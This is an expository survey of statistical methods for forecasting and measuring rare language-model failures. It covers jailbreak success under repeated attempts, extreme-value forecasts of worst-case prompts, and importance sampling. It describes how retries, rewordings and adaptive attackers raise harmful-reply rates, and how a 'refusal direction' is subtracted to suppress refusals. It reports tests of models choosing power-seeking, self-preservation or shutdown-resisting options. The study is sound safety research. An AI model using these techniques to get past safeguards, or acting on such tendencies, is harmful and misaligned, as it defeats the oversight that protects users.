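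### Forecasting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

The simplest way to extrapolate is to estimate each prompt's rate p as hits divided by attempts and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A prompt with no hits in 100 attempts then gets a rate of zero and is predicted never to fail, so the forecast is too low.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the hit counts of all the prompts together. This treats zero hits as evidence of a low rate, with the other prompts helping to show how low. They keep only the fitted exponent and start the forecast from the unbroken share they actually measured after n attempts:

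U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, this turns 33.4% at 100 attempts into 16.8% at 1,000, against a true value of 16.9%.

They tested the method on the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. But in six of the 12 cases the true success rate was above 97%, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points. In one of these cases, the method predicted 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted share of requests left unbroken, 3.6%, was nearly three times the true share of 1.3%.

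Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Forecasts by Hughes and colleagues also tended to be too low. If the exponent grows with N instead of staying fixed, both sets of forecasts would be too low.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why the older method, drawing a straight line through the curve on logarithmic axes, can go badly wrong. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their precision varies with N. The early part of the curve can also have a different slope from the rest. Suppose the unbroken share is

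U(N) = 0.9/N + 0.05/N^0.1

The first term dominates early and falls quickly, while the second hardly falls. A line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.03% of prompts will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but the correct figure is 2.0%, about 60 times as high.

Kazdan and colleagues also recommend fitting a beta distribution to the hit counts. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per prompt on programming and mathematics problems and harmful requests, and the beta forecasts came closest to the measured curves. The straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. But with 10,000 attempts they could not measure rates below about one in 10,000, and they acknowledge that a beta distribution may not match the real spread of rates. If it doesn't, more samples will not bring the forecast to the right answer.

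### Prompts that may never fail

A beta distribution assumes that every prompt breaks eventually. If a share π₀ of prompts has a rate of exactly zero, the unbroken share becomes

U(N) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × U_rest(N)

where U_rest is the curve for the other prompts. The share of broken prompts then levels off at 1 − π₀. Statisticians call this a zero-inflated model, or describe the never-failing prompts as a point mass at zero.

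In principle, a language model that samples from its full vocabulary can produce any harmful text in response to any prompt, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a positive chance. Brown and colleagues note that unlimited attempts would therefore solve every problem. In practice, some software discards the least likely tokens, which can make an answer impossible. Grading errors can also make it impossible for a correct answer to be marked correct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems because the answer key had a mistake.

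Ten thousand attempts are often too few to distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalyzed the data of Brown and colleagues and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had never solved 87 of 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts. If these zeros are taken literally, 71.3% of all problems would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 67.8% if every problem is credited with an extra half a success, a standard statistical adjustment.

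Whether to add half a success to the problems with zero successes hardly matters at 1,000 attempts, but it determines the result at a million. If the true success rate on those 87 problems is zero, 62% of all the problems remain unsolved. With the extra half a success, each of the 87 has a success rate of about one in 20,000, and the model would solve practically all of them.

Some harmful requests seem to have tiny but positive rates of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully about five times in a trillion, which is too rare for anyone to find by retrying. A reworded version of the same request had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, so a request that is safe in practice may be safe only in one particular wording.

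### Does the curve have a fixed exponent?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is an approximation. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models and measured the exponent as the steepness of the curve at each number of attempts, N. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

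The local exponent rises somewhat even under a beta distribution, because the power law holds only for large N. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, it rises from 0.13 at two attempts to 0.29 at 100, then stays close to 0.3. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, fits Biroli's measurements better. Its density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, so very hard prompts are scarcer than a beta distribution implies and the exponent keeps growing.

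Biroli fitted both models to a separate set of runs, with 100 random variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation, then compared the forecasts with the measured curve up to 10,000 attempts, each with a new variation. The log-normal version typically missed the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.2. The beta method of Feng and colleagues missed it by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other. A factor of two is not bad for an extrapolation from 100 variations to 10,000, but if Biroli is right, the beta method overestimates the unbroken share and so understates the danger, and the error grows with N.

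The judge is a weak point in this evidence. The main judge flagged 4.4% of replies, but on one model a blind human review agreed with only 14% of its flags. Biroli repeated the comparison with a stricter judge, and again with only the labels on which both judges agreed. The reviewer upheld 79% of the stricter judge's flags. The log-normal version still forecast better, which supports the shape of the curve, but Biroli warns that the fitted levels are not the rates of harm a person would find.

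### The reported switch to exponential decline

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, or with a weak one, they find the usual form. Under a strong attack on a weaker model, the unbroken share falls as

U(N) ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

which looks like a power law until N approaches 1/μ and then drops exponentially. In their explanation, μ depends on the safest prompts in the population. If some prompts have rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack gives even the safest prompt a minimum failure rate, μ is positive and every prompt will break fairly soon after 1/μ attempts.

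Biroli thinks that the size of the dataset can produce the same switch. A benchmark with a finite number of prompts has a hardest one. Once the others have broken, the unbroken share of a set of P prompts is just

U(N) ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / P

where p_min is the hardest prompt's rate. This is an exponential, whatever the distribution from which the prompts came. Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, and the switch came later in larger subsets. That is what should happen if the hardest prompt is responsible, since a larger set will usually contain a harder one. A minimum rate imposed by the attack would eventually hold the switch in the same place.

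The subset test is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle what happened in the experiments of Halder and colleagues, who used different attacks, and where both effects could be present. The judge can also matter, because one that wrongly flags a small share of harmless replies gives every prompt a minimum apparent failure rate. For one of Biroli's models, the switch came at about 100 attempts under the lenient judge, but the fitted curve puts it at about 20,000 under the strict one.

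The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the attack imposes a minimum rate, new requests will also break soon after 1/μ attempts. If the switch only reflects the hardest prompt in the benchmark, it is no guide to harder requests outside the benchmark, and extending the exponential to them would overstate how quickly they break.

### How far the counts can support a forecast

Small changes to the Beta(0.3, 3) example show how many attempts it can take to reveal such differences. In that example, 9.4% of prompts have failure rates under one in 10,000. Those rates are set to zero in the second row below and to exactly one in 10,000 in the third.

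| Unbroken share after | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.3, 3) | 33.4% | 16.9% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Hardest 9.4% never fail | 33.5% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| No rate below one in 10,000 | 33.4% | 16.2% | 4.2% | effectively 0 |

No realistic benchmark could separate these cases with 100 attempts per prompt. With a few hundred prompts it would be difficult even at 1,000.

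Singh and Singh prove a general version of this limit. If p is a prompt's chance of failing on a single attempt, making n attempts at each prompt reveals at most the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ across the prompts. The share of prompts that haven't failed after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which depends on powers up to p^k. The averages determine this share when k is at most n. When k is larger, they usually leave a range of possible values, and adding more prompts doesn't narrow it to a single value. For example, Singh and Singh construct a set of a few dozen distinct rates that gives exactly the same distribution of failures in 64 attempts as a uniform spread of rates. As k grows, however, the share that hasn't failed eventually falls exponentially for the constructed set, while for the uniform spread it keeps following a power law.

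How much this matters varies widely. Singh and Singh calculated the range of values that 16 attempts per problem would leave possible for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They assumed an unlimited supply of problems like those in Brown and colleagues' data. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the highest possible value was over 2,600 times the lowest. In the best of the four cases they studied, the ratio was 1.5. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics problems narrowed to about 3%.

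In three of the four cases, the beta forecasts were 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range for the unsolved share. In the fourth, a set of grade-school problems, the forecast was at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the problems in that set were easy, with success rates above 20%, but one was solved only 13 times in 10,000. A smooth distribution fitted to so many easy problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. Safety benchmarks could have the reverse problem if a model refuses nearly every request but often fails on a few.

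A forecast without any assumption about the distribution is possible, but it is wide. For k of at least n, the unbroken share must satisfy

U(n)^(k/n) ≤ U(k) ≤ U(n)

If a tester finds 33.4% of prompts unbroken after 100 attempts, then, ignoring sampling error, between 11% and 33.4% will be unbroken after 200. The lower limit applies if all prompts have the same failure rate, and the upper limit if the unbroken ones never fail. After 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share could be anywhere from practically zero to 33.4%.

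## Can a small test forecast the worst case at larger scale?

A deployed model receives prompts that no test included, and retrying the test prompts reveals little about the new ones. A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how dangerous the worst of the next 100,000 will be. *Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples, can help estimate this. Engineers have long used it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

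### The largest value in a sample

Draw n independent values from some distribution and keep the largest. As n grows, the distribution of that maximum may settle into a fixed shape, after suitable shifting and rescaling. If it does, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem says that the shape belongs to one of three families:

| Limit family | Upper tail of the original distribution | Example | Largest of n draws |
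|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Usually unbounded, falling faster than any power | Exponential, normal | Grows slowly (like log n for the exponential) |
| Fréchet | Unbounded, falling as a power | Pareto | Grows as a power of n |
| Reverse Weibull | Stops at an upper limit | Uniform | Approaches the limit |

A companion result from the 1970s, known as peaks over threshold, covers every value above a high threshold u and so makes use of more data than the single largest. If the maxima follow one of the three families, the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

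P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet family and a negative ξ to the reverse Weibull. In the Gumbel case, ξ is zero and the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Its logarithm is a straight line in y, which is easy to fit and extend.

Extending a line is awkward for a probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.01. If the threshold keeps rising tenfold each time, it reaches 1 at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 at one in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore transform each elicitation probability p into an *elicitation score*:

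ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.001 gives a score ψ of −1.93, 0.5 gives 0.37 and 0.99 gives 4.60. The score can be any real number, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts every score back to a valid probability.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts.
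2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability and convert it to a score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points, where S is the share of prompts scoring above ψ. The slope a is negative.
5. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the result back to a probability, written Q(n).

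The score that one prompt in n exceeds rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. This is the same as multiplying −log p by a constant factor. In the example, −log p falls from 6.91 at 1 in 100 to 4.61 at 1 in 1,000, a factor of two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Rarity of prompt | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
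| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The method would use ten points, but two are enough to determine a line. This power law concerns the number of different prompts, unlike the one for repeated attempts at a fixed set of prompts.

The theorem allows three families of distributions, so the choice of Gumbel needs a separate justification. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through n prompts for the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest that −log p for the worst prompt may follow a similar law. They present this as intuition and rely on experiments to support it.

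Extending the line also means assuming that some prompts, however rare, have elicitation probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. If a model's training kept every prompt's probability below 20%, a long enough extrapolation would overestimate the worst case.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to calculate three quantities.

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Its forecast is Q(n), which in the example is 0.13 for 100,000 prompts. This measure is useful for modeling an attacker who wants one jailbreak to reuse.

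The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts above a threshold τ. Its forecast is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals τ. With τ = 0.5, the line in the example gives a frequency of about one prompt in 47 million.

To forecast the *aggregate risk*, where each of n prompts gets a single run, Jones and colleagues draw a random rank for each prompt. They take the probability at that rank from the test results if the test reached it, and from the fitted line otherwise.

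If the line in the example holds throughout the riskiest 1% of prompts, that 1% alone would produce an average of 0.5 harmful outputs per 10,000 prompts. The chance of at least one harmful output in 10,000 prompts would be 39%, although the forecast for the worst single prompt is only 4.6%.

### Tests on dangerous substances

For each of 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out dangerous information. They discarded prompts that already contained a keyword from the answer. Sampling enough replies to every prompt would have taken a great deal of computation, so in most experiments they used as a proxy the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing the information. They could calculate this with one pass through the model.

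They then split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast worst-query risk with the actual maximum. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. This baseline predicts the extremes from typical prompts, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

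They measured error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The table shows the average errors as factors. Its last two rows come from a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous sentence | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous keyword | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
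| Aggregate risk, dangerous sentence | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The Gumbel-tail method beat the baseline in every comparison, by far the most when forecasting behavior frequency. The baseline moderately underestimated the top scores, which led it to vastly underestimate how many prompts cross a threshold. Adding test prompts also improved the Gumbel-tail forecasts much more than the baseline's.

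In the best-known result, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. For worst-query risk across the various test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of either 0.1% or 10% would count as correct for a true risk of 1%.

If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten come from the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The absolute errors were still below 0.02 on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

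The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. The forecast is Q(n), which each prompt has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding, so the worst of n prompts exceeds it about 63% of the time. Even a tester who knew Q(n) exactly would therefore underestimate the worst case in about 63% of deployments, not the half that Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would. By that standard, the Gumbel-tail method has a strong tendency to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating.

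### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

Checking for a fixed sentence can miss the many other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead counted the share of replies containing a keyword. They sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 replies per prompt where very few prompts had produced a hit. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast. In cases where the worst prompt stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded it in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

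Sampling noise can inflate the highest scores. If 1,000 prompts all had a true probability of 1% and each got 100 replies, the highest estimate would typically be 5% or 6%. Comparing test and deployment maxima won't reveal this inflation if both come from equally noisy estimates. A keyword can also appear in a reply that gives no useful help.

In the third set of tests, which used no attacks, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions on power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (copying its own weights or important information elsewhere). One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for updates. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned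 option.

Forecasts for the worst system prompt had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The gap narrowed to 0.14 versus 0.18 when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, which is when a forecast matters most. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does with open-ended tasks.

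### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues addressed the reliance on fixed sentences by estimating the probability of any harmful reply, using importance sampling. They then forecast the risk from new prompts without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

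This is the formula for at least one event in n runs, with the share of test prompts above τ in place of p.

They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts tracked the actual risk closely. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and, with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets. The formula also gives no chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test, so a tester who wants to forecast anything worse has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution.

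### How much ten points can support

With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores cover rarities from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which is one factor of ten. A forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the line fitted to those scores by two more factors of ten. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. When they averaged the behavior-frequency forecasts from many random test sets, the error on dangerous keywords fell from 0.80 powers of ten to 0.38, but a developer with only one test set can't do this averaging.

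Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated how much forecast error remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. They considered fitting a line to the top ten of 44 scores and extending it to 891 prompts. The typical error is as large as the rise in score between a 1-in-891 prompt and one about 25 times rarer. Part of this error is unavoidable because the worst prompt in any deployment depends on chance.

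The forecasts also tend to be too high, partly because the fit treats the highest test scores as slightly less rare than they are on average. For a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from about 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment has. At 1,000 times the test size, the multiple is nearly ten. This probably helps explain why so few of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low, and why they found that overestimates grew as forecasts went further beyond the test size. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias on a straight tail, but the scatter remains.

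Real tails can curve on the plot of log S against the score. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail gets steadily steeper on this plot. If the scores in the worked example were normally distributed and their tail passed through the same two measured points, the probability would be 0.085 at 1 in 100,000 instead of the forecast 0.13, and 0.37 at one in a billion instead of 0.67. If the tail flattened instead, the forecast would be too low.

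Fitting more points reduces the noise but brings in less extreme prompts, where the tail may have a different slope. Schwarzer and Niekum saw both effects on real conversations, using scores that don't measure harm. When the score was reply length, going from ten points to several hundred changed the average error roughly as theory predicts for a straight tail. When the score was how unlikely each reply was under a language model, the average error grew about sixfold as the number of points rose to 500.

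Jones and colleagues suggest testing which extreme-value family fits each case, modeling whether the test has reached the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. A generalized Pareto fit would estimate the tail's shape from the data, but this requires estimating an extra parameter from the same few high scores.

They also defend extrapolating beyond the scales they tested. Checking a forecast against billions of prompts would be prohibitively expensive, and they argue that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. "Slightly" seems too optimistic, because their deployment sets were less than 1,000 times as large as their test sets, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. The gap between 0.37 and 0.67 in the example comes entirely from extrapolating that far, and the two measured points aren't enough to show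 which curve is right.

### Kinds of prompt the test never saw

A forecast that extends a straight line through the test results can still be wrong if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed, and fitting a better curve would not help. Suppose that in the worked example one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains none, the method would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.13 for 100,000 prompts, while the actual figure would almost certainly be at least 0.9.

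Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on prompts from real users. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

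Those tests used 44 prompts to make each forecast, fewer than half as many as the smallest test sets of Jones and colleagues, and the range is based on each model's worst result. In a related experiment on the smallest Qwen3 model, the deployment set was always ten times as large as the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. So developers cannot count on the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found as a safety margin in other settings.

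No forecaster can predict scores that have little connection to the observed ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They fine-tune it so that a line fitted to its scores on a small test set correctly predicts its highest scores on a larger set. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the game and 3.2-fold on toxic prompts.

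The method needs many high-scoring examples during training, and it worked on the kinds of prompts included in training. But in early runs on toxic prompts, models ended up answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

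### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when this assumption fails. They hope that past prompts will often represent future ones well enough for developers to build test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test.

There is some support for this in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from conversations with GPT-5.2, then prompts from its own conversations after release, in the same simulated environment. Only the prompts differed, so comparing the rates of misbehavior isolated the effect of the change in traffic. Even with a perfect copy of the real environment, that change would have caused errors of up to 2.5-fold. They also found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive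 models, which suggests testing on the most recent prompts available.

Those results concern average rates, and they exclude business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The worst case is much more sensitive to small changes than average rates are. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have one-in-n scores that are arbitrarily far apart. Their construction adds a very risky kind of prompt at a rate of two in n, which means changing two prompts in a deployment of a million.

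The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of words, then measured how often the strings triggered extremely long or repetitive replies. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary, so the researchers treat their results as a controlled basis for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in deployment.

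Schwarzer and Niekum show that if prompts above any given high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a developer can compensate for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.046 to 0.13. The factor of ten is hard to justify, because the prompts that matter are too rare to compare.

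### Attackers who learn from failure

The misuse forecasts assume attackers who send prompts without learning from the results. A real attacker can drop the approaches that fail and refine those that nearly work, so after 1,000 attempts the later prompts no longer resemble random draws from the original source. The number of prompts is then a poor predictor of how far into the tail the attacker has reached.

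Rewording a request, without any special trick, can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and sampled 100 replies to each from Llama-3.1-8B, which gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests. When they replaced each request with the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the share rose to 61%. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%. They chose the rewordings using risk estimates that an attacker wouldn't have, but an attacker could look for effective rewordings by trial and error.

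In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when attacks in deployment are stronger than those in the test. They made forecasts from the mildest family of attacks and checked them against the other families. The typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. One alternative is to search directly for the most dangerous prompts, as an attacker would, but they point out that such a search can find prompts too rare to come up in practice and can miss dangerous ones by searching in the wrong place. They suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in recent traffic to judge how close the model is to a failure. The forecast could then follow gradual changes in how people use the model, but it would give much less warning of a new jailbreak that works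 reliably the first time someone sends it.

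## How can a very rare behavior be measured without millions of runs?

Forecasts of the worst prompt depend on measured elicitation probabilities, and plain repetition is an expensive way to measure a small one. If a behavior has per-run probability p, n independent runs will show it about np times, and that count typically varies by about √(np) from one test to the next. The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

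√(np) / (np) = 1/√(np)

Estimating a behavior's rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences. That means a million runs for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and 100 million for one that occurs once in a million. A tester who can accept an error of 50% needs only four occurrences, but at one in a million that still takes 4 million runs.

Evaluators can use fewer runs by deliberately making the behavior more common, measuring its rate under those conditions, and estimating the original rate from the result. With most of these methods, the estimate can be badly wrong, often with no visible sign.

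### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test gives reply x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if not. Then

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over replies drawn from the altered model. So the tester samples n replies from that model, gives each harmful one the weight w = P(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. A reply that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts for one-thousandth of an event. The estimate is correct on average for any altered model that can produce every harmful reply the original can. Its precision depends on the variance

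Var = (1/n) × [Σ Q(x) w(x)² h(x) − p²]

An ideal altered model would give only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal p, the variance would be zero and a single run would give p exactly. Building that model would require already knowing p, so the practical aim is to make all the harmful replies more common by about the same factor.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request once in 10,000 runs, sometimes with plain instructions and more often with instructions inside a story. Compare two altered models, each of which answers harmfully in 25% of runs:

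| Kind of harmful reply | Original model | Altered model A | Weight under A | Altered model B | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.00008 |
| Inside a story | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 8 |

With model A, 500 runs produce about 125 harmful replies. The estimate is 125 × 0.0004 / 500 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 8%. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 million runs to reach the same relative error.

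Model B almost never tells the story. In 99.5% of 500-run tests, no story appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. The weights in such a test are all equal, so the usual error calculation would again give about 8%. In nearly all the remaining tests, one story with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.016, which is 160 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single test is likely to be close to the true value.

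Importance sampling doesn't remove a judge's false alarms, and in a small test a single one can make the estimate far too high. In this example, a harmless reply has an average weight of about 1.3, because the original model gives such replies slightly more often than the altered one. One false alarm in 500 runs would therefore add about 0.0027 to the estimate, which is 27 times the true rate.

### Building the altered model

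Angell and colleagues make their altered model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) without retraining it. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through the model and took the difference between the average activations for each set as a "refusal direction". While the model writes, they subtract some share of the activation along that direction, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

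Steering harder produces more harmful replies but moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Two adjustments keep sampling closer to the original model. The first draws each token from a mixture of the two models in which the original has a share α, so no token's probability ratio P/Q can exceed 1/α. The second uses the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. Every token after the switch then has a ratio of exactly 1, and a reply that has started to comply may well continue to do so.

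Angell and colleagues chose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point using 10% of the requests. They sampled replies to these requests from altered models with random settings, then selected the setting that made the harmful replies most probable, counting each reply by its importance weight. They used that setting for all the requests.

On most requests, estimates from 1,000 altered replies agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, tested with 20 leading but harmless questions each, where it did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest where the behavior was rarest.

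The check against direct counts is weak for the rarest behavior. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 produces no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison. If such a request produces a harmful reply and stays in, its measured rate is at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true rate. The direct counts therefore don't confirm their estimates far below one in 10,000, including the estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4.

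The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on models with public parameters. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, targeted much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model. A smooth training signal pushes the copy toward the event, so they don't need to have seen the event first. A penalty at each token keeps the copy close to the original. They adjust the penalty's strength during training by tracking the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is close to the number of hits when the weights are even and close to 1 when one weight dominates.

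They tested this on more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. On events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Direct sampling is so inefficient at those rates that any working method will look good by comparison, so this result doesn't show that the method is 40 times better than steering. The estimates were also rough. With 128 runs per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 on average. The test also only measured how often particular tokens appeared, which a program can check perfectly, whereas identifying dangerous behavior requires a judge.

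### Why long agent runs are harder

The weight of a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

w(x) = [P(x₁)/Q(x₁)] × [P(x₂)/Q(x₂)] × … × [P(x_T)/Q(x_T)]

where each probability depends on the text so far. Yang and colleagues point out that even modest differences at individual tokens can build up over a long run and make the weights extremely uneven.

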